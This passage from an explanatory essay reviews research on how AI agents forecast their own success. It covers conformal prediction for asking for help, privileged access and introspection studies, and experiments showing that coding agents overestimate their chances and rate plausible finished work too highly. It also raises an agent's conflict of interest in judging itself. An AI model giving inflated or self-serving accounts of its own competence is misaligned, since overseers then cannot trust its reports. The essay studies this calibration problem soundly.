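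When the obstacles stayed put, assessing once at the start worked as well as assessing repeatedly, and both led to more deliveries than choosing at random. When the obstacles moved, the robot that could reassess made significantly more deliveries than either alternative. In a further test, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. The rise also matters, because a robot that can only lose confidence would stop for dangers that have passed.

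These were favourable conditions. The robot monitored craters and dust, the same things the researchers moved. Its internal model matched the simulated world perfectly, except for the unknown obstacles. A slow puncture would not have triggered anything unless the designers had told the robot to monitor its speed.

Reassessment starts from the new observations but still uses the old model. Suppose the truck's model has the gang moving at half its real speed. When the gang turns up much closer than predicted, the truck will reassess using the gang's correct position. But the new forecast will still have the gang moving at half speed, so it may well be too optimistic again.

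### How a language model estimates its own chances

The truck can run simulations because its designers gave it an explicit model of the roads and the gang. Israelsen and colleagues note that it is much harder to get full predictions of the outcome from agents without such a model. A language model may contain a lot of information about how software projects go wrong, but nobody can extract it as a table of probabilities. Researchers mostly get self-assessments in three other ways.

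The simplest method is to describe the task in a prompt and ask the agent for the probability that it will succeed. The model then writes a number such as "80%". This works before, during or after a task, and with any model that produces text. MetaCogAgent's agents rate their confidence this way. But the model generates the number as it generates any other text, so there is no guarantee that the agent will succeed on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%.

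Another way to get the agent's estimate is to use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A developer can end the prompt with "Will you complete this task, yes or no?" and look at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written answer. If "yes" gets 0.60 and "no" gets 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the estimated chance of success is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%.

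The same method can estimate confidence in an answer from the probability of the answer's own tokens, but that probability depends on the wording as well as the content. A model might give 0.40 to "Canberra" and 0.35 to "It's Canberra". Each answer looks doubtful, although the two name the same city and have a combined probability of 0.75. The probabilities can also be badly inflated, as GPT-4.1's were, and not every company lets users see them.

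The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers mean the same thing, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because the measured confidence is then 100%.

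Agreement between repeated attempts is especially hard to use as a test for agents, because their actions have effects. Sending a truck out ten times to decide whether to send it at all would be impractical, for example. A coding agent can try a task several times in separate copies of a project, but two correct solutions may look completely different. Developers then have to compare what the programs do, which may be nearly as hard as checking whether they are right.

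Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did much of the early work on self-evaluation in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models that are now very old. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models answer open questions and then estimate the probability that a given answer was true. The estimates improved when the model first saw several other answers it had produced, which in effect combines token probabilities with repeated answers.

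In their last method, which is the closest to what a dispatcher needs, they trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. The models did well on familiar kinds of question. Their predictions carried over to some extent to new kinds, but were less well calibrated there. Liu and van der Schaar cite this paper as evidence that language models can't reliably assess what they can do, while its title is more optimistic, and both readings are fair given these results.

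Confidence in single answers doesn't translate directly into confidence in a long task. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right is only 54%. But agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which raises the chance of success. No general formula combines these effects, so researchers have to test forecasts of whole tasks directly.

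### Asking for help

An agent that doubts it can finish a task alone can ask someone for help instead of carrying on or giving up. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) treat control as a matter of degree, from full control by the robot to full control by a person. They propose giving a robot as much autonomy as its current competence justifies. Surprises trigger self-assessments, which are used to decide when to change the level of autonomy.

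*Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, by Thierauf, Law and colleagues, describes a robot that recognises failures and looks for ways to fix them with its human teammates. Asking for help after a failure is sensible when a person can put it right, as with a jammed gripper. If the failure can't be undone, as when a truck loses its cargo of doughnuts, the agent needs to ask beforehand.

The robot needs a cut-off for how uncertain it can be before it asks for help. If the cut-off is too strict, the robot will ask people too many questions, and if it's too loose, the robot will make avoidable mistakes. Basing the cut-off on the robot's raw probabilities is risky because they may be inflated. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, addresses this by setting the cut-off from past cases where the right action is known.

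Suppose the truck's designers collect 99 such cases at road junctions. For each one, they record the probability the software gave to the correct turn. They want the truck to keep the correct turn among its options in at least 90% of new cases, so they put the 99 probabilities in order and use the tenth lowest, say 0.20, as the cut-off. At a new junction, the truck keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If only one option remains, the truck takes it. Otherwise, it asks the dispatcher.

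| Junction | Left | Straight on | Right | Back | What the truck does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Turns left |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Asks whether to go left or straight on |

The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. If the software is overconfident and often gives the right turn a very low probability, the cut-off, which is the tenth-lowest value, will also be very low. More options will then pass it, and the truck will ask more often.

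*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to language models that plan for robots. In its example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. If more than one passes the cut-off, the robot asks the person to choose.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks, so the error rate can exceed 10% when it doesn't ask. Suppose the truck asks at half of all junctions, and the correct turn is always among the options it offers. All the errors then occur at the other half, so if the correct turn is missing at 10% of junctions overall, the truck goes wrong at 20% of the junctions where it acts alone.

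The guarantee also requires the new cases to be like the old ones. A cut-off based on village junctions could be wrong in a city, and unfamiliar places are where the truck most needs to know when to ask for help. The truck could therefore also use the meta-assessment that Cao and colleagues developed, and ask for help whenever it indicates that the first forecast may be unreliable.

Conformal prediction can apply to a whole run as well as to a single step. Israelsen and colleagues describe a version by Guyer and Dietterich that gives a calibrated probability that an agent's total reward will fall within a range the user chooses. A dispatcher could use this probability before the truck leaves to decide whether to have someone on call.

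Asking a person helps only if they have a better answer than the agent, and the participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues often didn't. People can easily say which bowl they meant, because the question is about their own wishes. If the dispatcher doesn't know which way the gang went, the truck would do better to ask whether the delivery is worth the risk.

A robot can also learn from the replies. Israelsen and colleagues describe "competence-aware" systems, developed by Basich and colleagues, that use human feedback to learn how much autonomy suits each situation. If the dispatcher approves the truck's choice at the same junction every night, the truck can stop asking there. But these systems learn about one particular task, so a truck that had learned when to ask on its usual round would have to learn again on a new one.

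## Whether an agent knows things about its competence that others cannot see

An outsider with copies of the truck's map, plan and sensor readings could forecast its success as well as the truck does. An agent built on a language model may be different, because nobody can inspect what it knows the way they can inspect a map. It may contain signs of its own uncertainty that no record of its past results would reveal, much as a person can tell that they have forgotten a name before they try to say it. Researchers call this privileged access, meaning that the agent can use information about its own state that an equally well-informed outsider cannot.

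If an outsider who studies the records of an agent's past tasks can forecast its success as accurately as the agent does, self-assessment has no advantage in information. An owner who worries about the agent's motives could then give the job to the outsider without losing accuracy. If the agent forecasts better, the owner has to weigh the accuracy lost by replacing it against the agent's conflict of interest in judging itself.

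### The standard test

An agent that has seen thousands of its own results should predict its performance better than an outsider who has seen none, but that would only show that the records are useful. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced what is now the standard test, which gives both sides the same records. They train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models then predict what the first will do on new tasks. If the first model does better, the records can't explain its advantage.

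Model A might predict itself better than model B predicts it only because A is the better predictor in general, so the researchers also have both models predict B. If A predicts both models best, A is probably just more capable. If each model predicts itself best, both seem to have information that the other lacks.

"Equally well-informed" also needs some limit on effort, since an outsider with a complete copy of a model could run it and watch what happens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Under its definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less and no special knowledge. In the paper's example, a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can say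 correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. By the same reasoning, an agent that rereads its work and finds a mistake hasn't shown privileged access, because another reader might have found it just as easily.

Researchers have looked for privileged access in three abilities: predicting what a model will do, predicting whether its answer will be correct, and reporting something about its internal state. A dispatcher mainly needs to know whether the agent will succeed, but much of the evidence concerns the first and third abilities, and a model may have privileged access in one ability without having it in another.

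### Predicting behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict small properties of their own replies. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of what it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". Models also predicted whether a number they would give was even, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained the models on 30,000 examples from six sets of tasks and tested them on six others.

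This table gives the share of correct predictions for two of the models:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable of the two. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, before they matched Llama's predictions of itself. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but the older GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

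In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data included no examples of GPT-4o predicting its own behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had only memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

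A possible explanation is that the model works out its reply internally and identifies the property before writing anything. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared on longer outputs. The trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Training on self-prediction did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

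A task that takes an agent several hours is much more like the story than the second letter of "Fuji". The agent can't work out thousands of actions, and the environment's response to each, in the instant before it forecasts. It might still judge a long task by other means, such as recognising a type of problem it is bad at, but an outsider with the agent's records could recognise that too.

Explanations offer another way to test what a model knows about its own behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

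(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements. For example, the GPT-5 family scored 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models.

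The advantage was consistent across all five families, but an outsider's explanation still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The outsiders had explained their own identical answers without studying any record of how the other model decided its cases, so this is a weaker test than Binder's. Some of the advantage may come from the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which the other models didn't see. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma 3 models produce no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

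*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) gave outsiders the same records as the model and found that the model had no advantage over them. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour.

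They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 of these questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. On new questions, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's records and saw only the conversation, did about as well or slightly better.

The question is still open, because Li and colleagues (2026) did find privileged access in the same two models on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, both models may have to learn the target's general habits before private information can make a difference, and this takes longer when the questions are varied. In that case nearly 24,000 examples were too few, and most owners will never have that many records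 of an agent's runs.

### Predicting correctness

A model could predict its own behaviour perfectly and still be unable to identify its errors. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia can predict that it will answer "Canberra" just by working out its answer, but predicting that the answer will be correct requires information about Australia or about how reliable the model's memory is on such questions.

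In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of the standard test on correctness, with results that Binder and colleagues describe as mixed but generally positive. Later work was less favourable. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions Llama would get right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When they could also see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

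The first comparison has limited value as evidence because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that always forecast success would probably have scored about as well as either model. The two results may be equal because neither predictor learned much about which questions Llama would fail.

Xiao and colleagues have better evidence for the value of outside records. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to judge answers from eight models. This "generalized correctness model" had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama3.1-8B's answers, compared with 0.86 for an assessor trained only on that model's record. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. An assessor can thus learn about one model's failures from the failures of others, presumably because many questions are hard for all of them.

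The same assessor beat Llama3-70B's own confidence by 0.265 in AUROC. Only the assessor had trained on past results, so this isn't a fair test of privileged access, but it does show that an outsider with good records can be far more useful than a model's untrained confidence. On a new set of questions, the assessor still ranked answers well but needed some results from that set to correct its probability estimates.

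### How agreement between models hides private information

If models mostly fail on the same questions, an outside model may predict another model's results well using only information about itself. Suppose models A and B each attempt 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them they are either both right or both wrong. A classifier that reads B's internal states and perfectly predicts when B is right, but has no information about A, would predict A's results correctly on those 800 questions and incorrectly on the other 200.

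A classifier that reads A's internal states could be correct about A 80% of the time on every kind of question. It would also get 800 of the 1,000 right, but on the 200 questions where the models differ, it would get 160 right, while the classifier reading B would get none.

| Classifier predicting A's results | Models agree (800) | Models disagree (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads B's internal states | 800 | 0 | 800 |
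| Reads A's internal states | 640 | 160 | 800 |

In *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested whether something like this had misled earlier researchers. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). The models answered factual recall questions from the Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets and mathematics problems from MATH and GSM1K.

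A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of each question, before the model began its answer, and trained simple classifiers to predict from them whether the answer would be correct. For each target model, they compared a classifier that used the target's own numbers with classifiers that used another model's numbers for the same question. They trained all the classifiers to predict whether the target's answers were correct.

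Across all the questions, classifiers that read the target model's own states had no general advantage over those that read other models' states. The outside classifiers did as well in mathematics for all three models and on factual questions for two. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's factual answers slightly better than the other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers, so Gemma may just represent questions in a more useful way.

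The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the target's own states predicted its factual answers better than the outsider's did, for every model and every factual dataset. The target's states still had no advantage in mathematics.

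The researchers repeated the analysis with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, added as both a target and an outsider. For this version, the table shows the AUROC from a model's own states minus the AUROC from the best outsider. Each range covers the three factual datasets.

| Target model | Factual, all questions | Factual, where models disagree | MATH, where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.010 |
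| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0 to +0.022 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not a gain of five points in accuracy. The largest difference in the table, for Gemma on TriviaQA, closed 6.8% of that distance. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outsider, which is no better than chance, and about 0.53 for Gemma itself. The differences were larger at the best single layer, up to 0.08, but even there the classifiers predicted these answers poorly.

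The method also puts the outsider, B, at a disadvantage. Whenever the two models disagree, any sign in B's states that B will succeed is a sign that A will fail. In the example above, the classifier that read B got none of the 200 disagreements right, while random guessing would have got about 100. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from misleading information about B rather than useful information about A. The gap is still evidence that each model's states contain something specific to that model, but it is probably larger than the benefit an owner would get from using that information. The owner also can't tell in advance which questions the models will disagree on.

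The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model retrieving a fact from memory. This retrieval succeeds for different facts in different models, which may be where the private information comes from. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to any model.

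They also reduced each question to its names and nouns, so that the classifiers could use only its topic. On the factual datasets, the classifiers kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. An outsider can learn from a model's record that it is weak on, say, Portuguese football, so most of the signal need not be private even where private information exists.

The subjects did not include coding, and agents' work usually combines recall with reasoning. An agent might have privileged access to whether it remembers how a software library works, but not to whether it can find a bug in an unfamiliar program.

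### Information that the agent contains but may not report

The classifiers in this study are separate programs that take numbers from inside a model as input. They show that the information is present, but not that the model can put it into words or use it when asked for a forecast. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap: models' explanations told the people reading them much less about correctness than the models' internal probabilities did.

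An agent's designer can also access private information of this kind. The internal states of a standard language model depend only on its parameters and the text it has processed, including any hidden reasoning. The designer has both, so can reproduce the states exactly or record them during the run. Running a simple classifier on them takes very little compute. An outside institute that can only send questions and read answers can't do this.

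For a language model, the results in *Masked by Consensus* support giving a separate assessor access to the agent's internal states at least as much as they support asking the agent about its own competence. The agent would have an advantage over its designer only if it could use these states better than the designer's tools can, or with fewer resources.

### Reporting an internal state

An agent that could accurately report what is happening inside it might warn a dispatcher that it is guessing. But a report can sound like self-knowledge when the agent has only inferred it from visible text. Song and colleagues showed this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a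 "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

The models did no better than chance at judging temperature, whether their own or another model's. This is weak evidence about competence, because software normally applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities for the next word. The model may therefore have had no internal information about its temperature.

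In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model could notice a change made directly to its internal state. He recorded the model's internal numbers while it read text in capital letters and subtracted those for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's internal numbers during a different conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this.

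Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both since replaced, detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that they may have invented other details in their reports.

He also tested whether a model could tell which words were its own. When he inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it didn't belong, the model later called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal states, it accepted the word as intended. The model evidently used information from its internal states to judge this, so someone could deceive it by changing them.

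Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't show that a model monitors its own states. The injection makes the model's state unusual, so the model might only detect that something is odd. To test this, they added trials in which they left the model's internal numbers unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could detect injections, but they also reported injections in many of these trials. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

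Singh and colleagues couldn't run this experiment on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, so that model may behave differently. They also re-examined a task in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal states. A classifier given only a basic encoding of the input did as well as the models, which suggests that the models didn't need access to their internal states to do the task. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't rule it out.

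Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in their strong sense. The model must have privileged access, and its report must come from a representation of its own state, not just from a process that the state triggers. They compare a report that is only triggered to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number is too high. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in their sense.

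That distinction matters less to a dispatcher. A simple alarm that goes off when the truck is likely to fail would be useful whether or not it counts as introspection. It would be useful even if it couldn't tell a faulty sensor from a strange road, since either could be a reason to stop and reassess. But the alarm would have to respond specifically to likely failure, and the injection experiments don't test whether a model's reports do that.

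### An experiment on long agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from single answers, single decisions or even single letters. To find out whether agents have privileged access to their competence on long tasks, researchers could have two similarly capable agents, A and B, attempt the same tasks several times each, using the same tools. They would then compare four forecasts of A's success:

| Forecaster | What it has to work with |
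|---|---|
| A | A's past results and its run so far |
| B | The same results and a full transcript of A's run |
| An assessor trained on several agents | A's past results, other agents' results and the transcript |
| A classifier on A's internal states | A's past results and the internal states recorded during the run |

Both agents would forecast before the task, halfway through and at the end, with the same computing budget. B's transcript would have to include A's hidden reasoning, or A could forecast better just because it had read more. The researchers would then swap the roles of A and B. They would also keep some types of task out of the training data and make sure the forecasts had no effect on either agent.

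Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that a forecaster can get a high overall AUROC just by knowing which tasks are hard, so the scoring should compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. It should also give separate results for tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed. The design includes the assessor trained on several agents because B's own strengths would mislead B on those tasks.

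If A and B each forecast themselves better than any outsider does, including on new types of task, that would be strong evidence of privileged access to competence. If the classifier beats A's own forecasts, A contains useful information that it doesn't report, and its owner should read the internal states instead of asking it. If B or the assessor matches both A and the classifier, an outside evaluator with the records and the transcript would lose nothing by ignoring A's opinion.

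The experiment would have to be large if the advantage is as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found. On rough assumptions, reliably detecting a difference of 0.03 in AUROC takes about 2,000 tasks on which the agents disagree. If they agree on 80% of tasks, the experiment needs about 10,000 tasks in total, and each might take an agent hours. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take only about 1,000 tasks. That would probably be enough for choosing an evaluator, because an advantage too small to detect with 1,000 tasks would rarely change a dispatcher's decision.

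## How well agents predict their own success

A dispatcher can check an agent's forecasts of its own success by comparing them with the results, without knowing where the forecasts come from. Researchers have done this mostly with coding agents, because automatic tests can determine whether the work succeeded. These agents usually overestimate how well they will do.

### Short tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. The first used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers showed a model each task, asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt, and warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a serious mistake. The model did the task in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it, because a model might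 otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast.

The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no less overconfident. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and the more capable models also seemed better at telling which tasks they would solve. But the Claude models had more room to improve at this, since most of them were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

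### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model played a contractor and received nine offers of work in a row. For each, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed. The model received the result of each contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in the conversation so that the model could learn from it.

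Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had solved. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were unsolvable. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined every contract. A perfect forecaster would earn $0.50 per contract.

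This was a favourable test because it contained no borderline tasks and the models had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. But every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

Some models nevertheless learned to make money. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate changed little, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

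The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Their average forecasts also fell much less than their acceptance rates. To explain this, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cut-off that each model applied to its own forecasts. At the cut-off p, a rational contractor with a balance of w dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining:

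p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value the contractor places on each balance. Suppose a model with a balance of zero accepts only above 75%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.75 + 0.25 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −3. Losing a dollar matters three times as much to this model as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. When many forecasts lie just above a high cut-off, a small loss of confidence is enough to turn many acceptances into refusals.

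Nearly all the decisions were consistent with such a cut-off. The models chose fairly rationally given their forecasts, but earned less than they could have because the forecasts were too high. This suggests an owner should concentrate on correcting the forecasts, or set a stricter cut-off, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in effect did for itself.

### Forecasts after every step

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs in Python projects. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. It gave a new forecast after each call and a final one after submitting its work. The researchers told each agent that they were judging the accuracy of its forecasts, not its success at the tasks, so it had no obvious reason to sound optimistic.

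In tests by Barkan and colleagues, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models and settings tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

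The Sonnet models' discrimination, or ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, improved early in a task and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and it rose slowly but kept rising on tasks they went on to fail. As a hypothetical example, a model might give the first group an 85% chance of success and the second 65% after ten calls, but 92% and 90% after forty. A dispatcher would then learn more from the early forecast than from the late one. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the difference in confidence between the two groups when asked to reflect on their submitted work.

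### Before, during and after harder tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder work. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solving a task meant changing an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. For each task, a fresh instance of the agent's own model estimated the agent's chance of success. This instance could read the project's files but not run or change anything.

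The researchers asked for estimates before the work, at three points during it, and afterwards, when the estimator could see the finished code. In another version of the final review, they told the estimator to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
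| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Agents made confident mistakes much more often when they failed than when they succeeded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 for forecasts made before or after the work. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

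Forecasts made before the work discriminated between successes and failures slightly better than those from the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference may be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for discrimination was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The difference was in the same direction for all three models, but three independent comparisons would all agree in direction a quarter of the time if there were no real difference.

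One possible explanation is that finished code can look convincing. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Beforehand, the estimator gave the agent a 45% chance of success because the task required knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing plausible code, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but the code failed.

Estimates made during the work fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but they fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. Stopping Claude's runs when the estimate became low would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failed ones. From the halfway point on, Gemini's estimates were better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

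Confidence fell here but rose for the Sonnet models in the earlier experiment, which may be because different agents gave the ratings. The Sonnet models rated their own chances as they worked, whereas here a fresh instance read a record of unfinished work. Partial work may well look worse to a newcomer than to the agent that knows what it plans to do next. The models and tasks also differed.

### Looking for bugs, and other corrections

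Asking the reviewer to find bugs lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. A reviewer could do this by subtracting the same amount from every forecast, which would reduce overconfidence without identifying any more failures. GPT's reviewer did roughly that, lowering its forecasts by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures. Gemini's lowered them by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests they found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

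The instruction to look for bugs helped on one task, which required fixing how a library catalogue handles an identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs correctly noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. A bug-focused review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

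When the only problem is that the numbers are too high, a statistical correction works better. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which uses known results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into realistic ones. It cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, while the search for bugs had an error of 0.30. But AUROC stays at 0.58, so the corrected numbers would hardly distinguish one task from another, as with GPT-4.1's corrected probabilities.

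The researchers also checked whether models were overconfident because they favoured their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own code an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's code 51%, while Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's code 91%. Only GPT rated its own code higher, and every average was too high, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The 13% figure makes the predictions look worse than they were, because a shared prediction of success is presumably right only if all three agents succeed, and Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the models to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks,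 and 38% of the shared predictions were right. A dispatcher could therefore treat disagreement as a useful warning, but should not rely much on agreement.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an agent can accept contracts on the same terms as before, earning $1 for success and paying $1 for failure. Its expected profit per contract is

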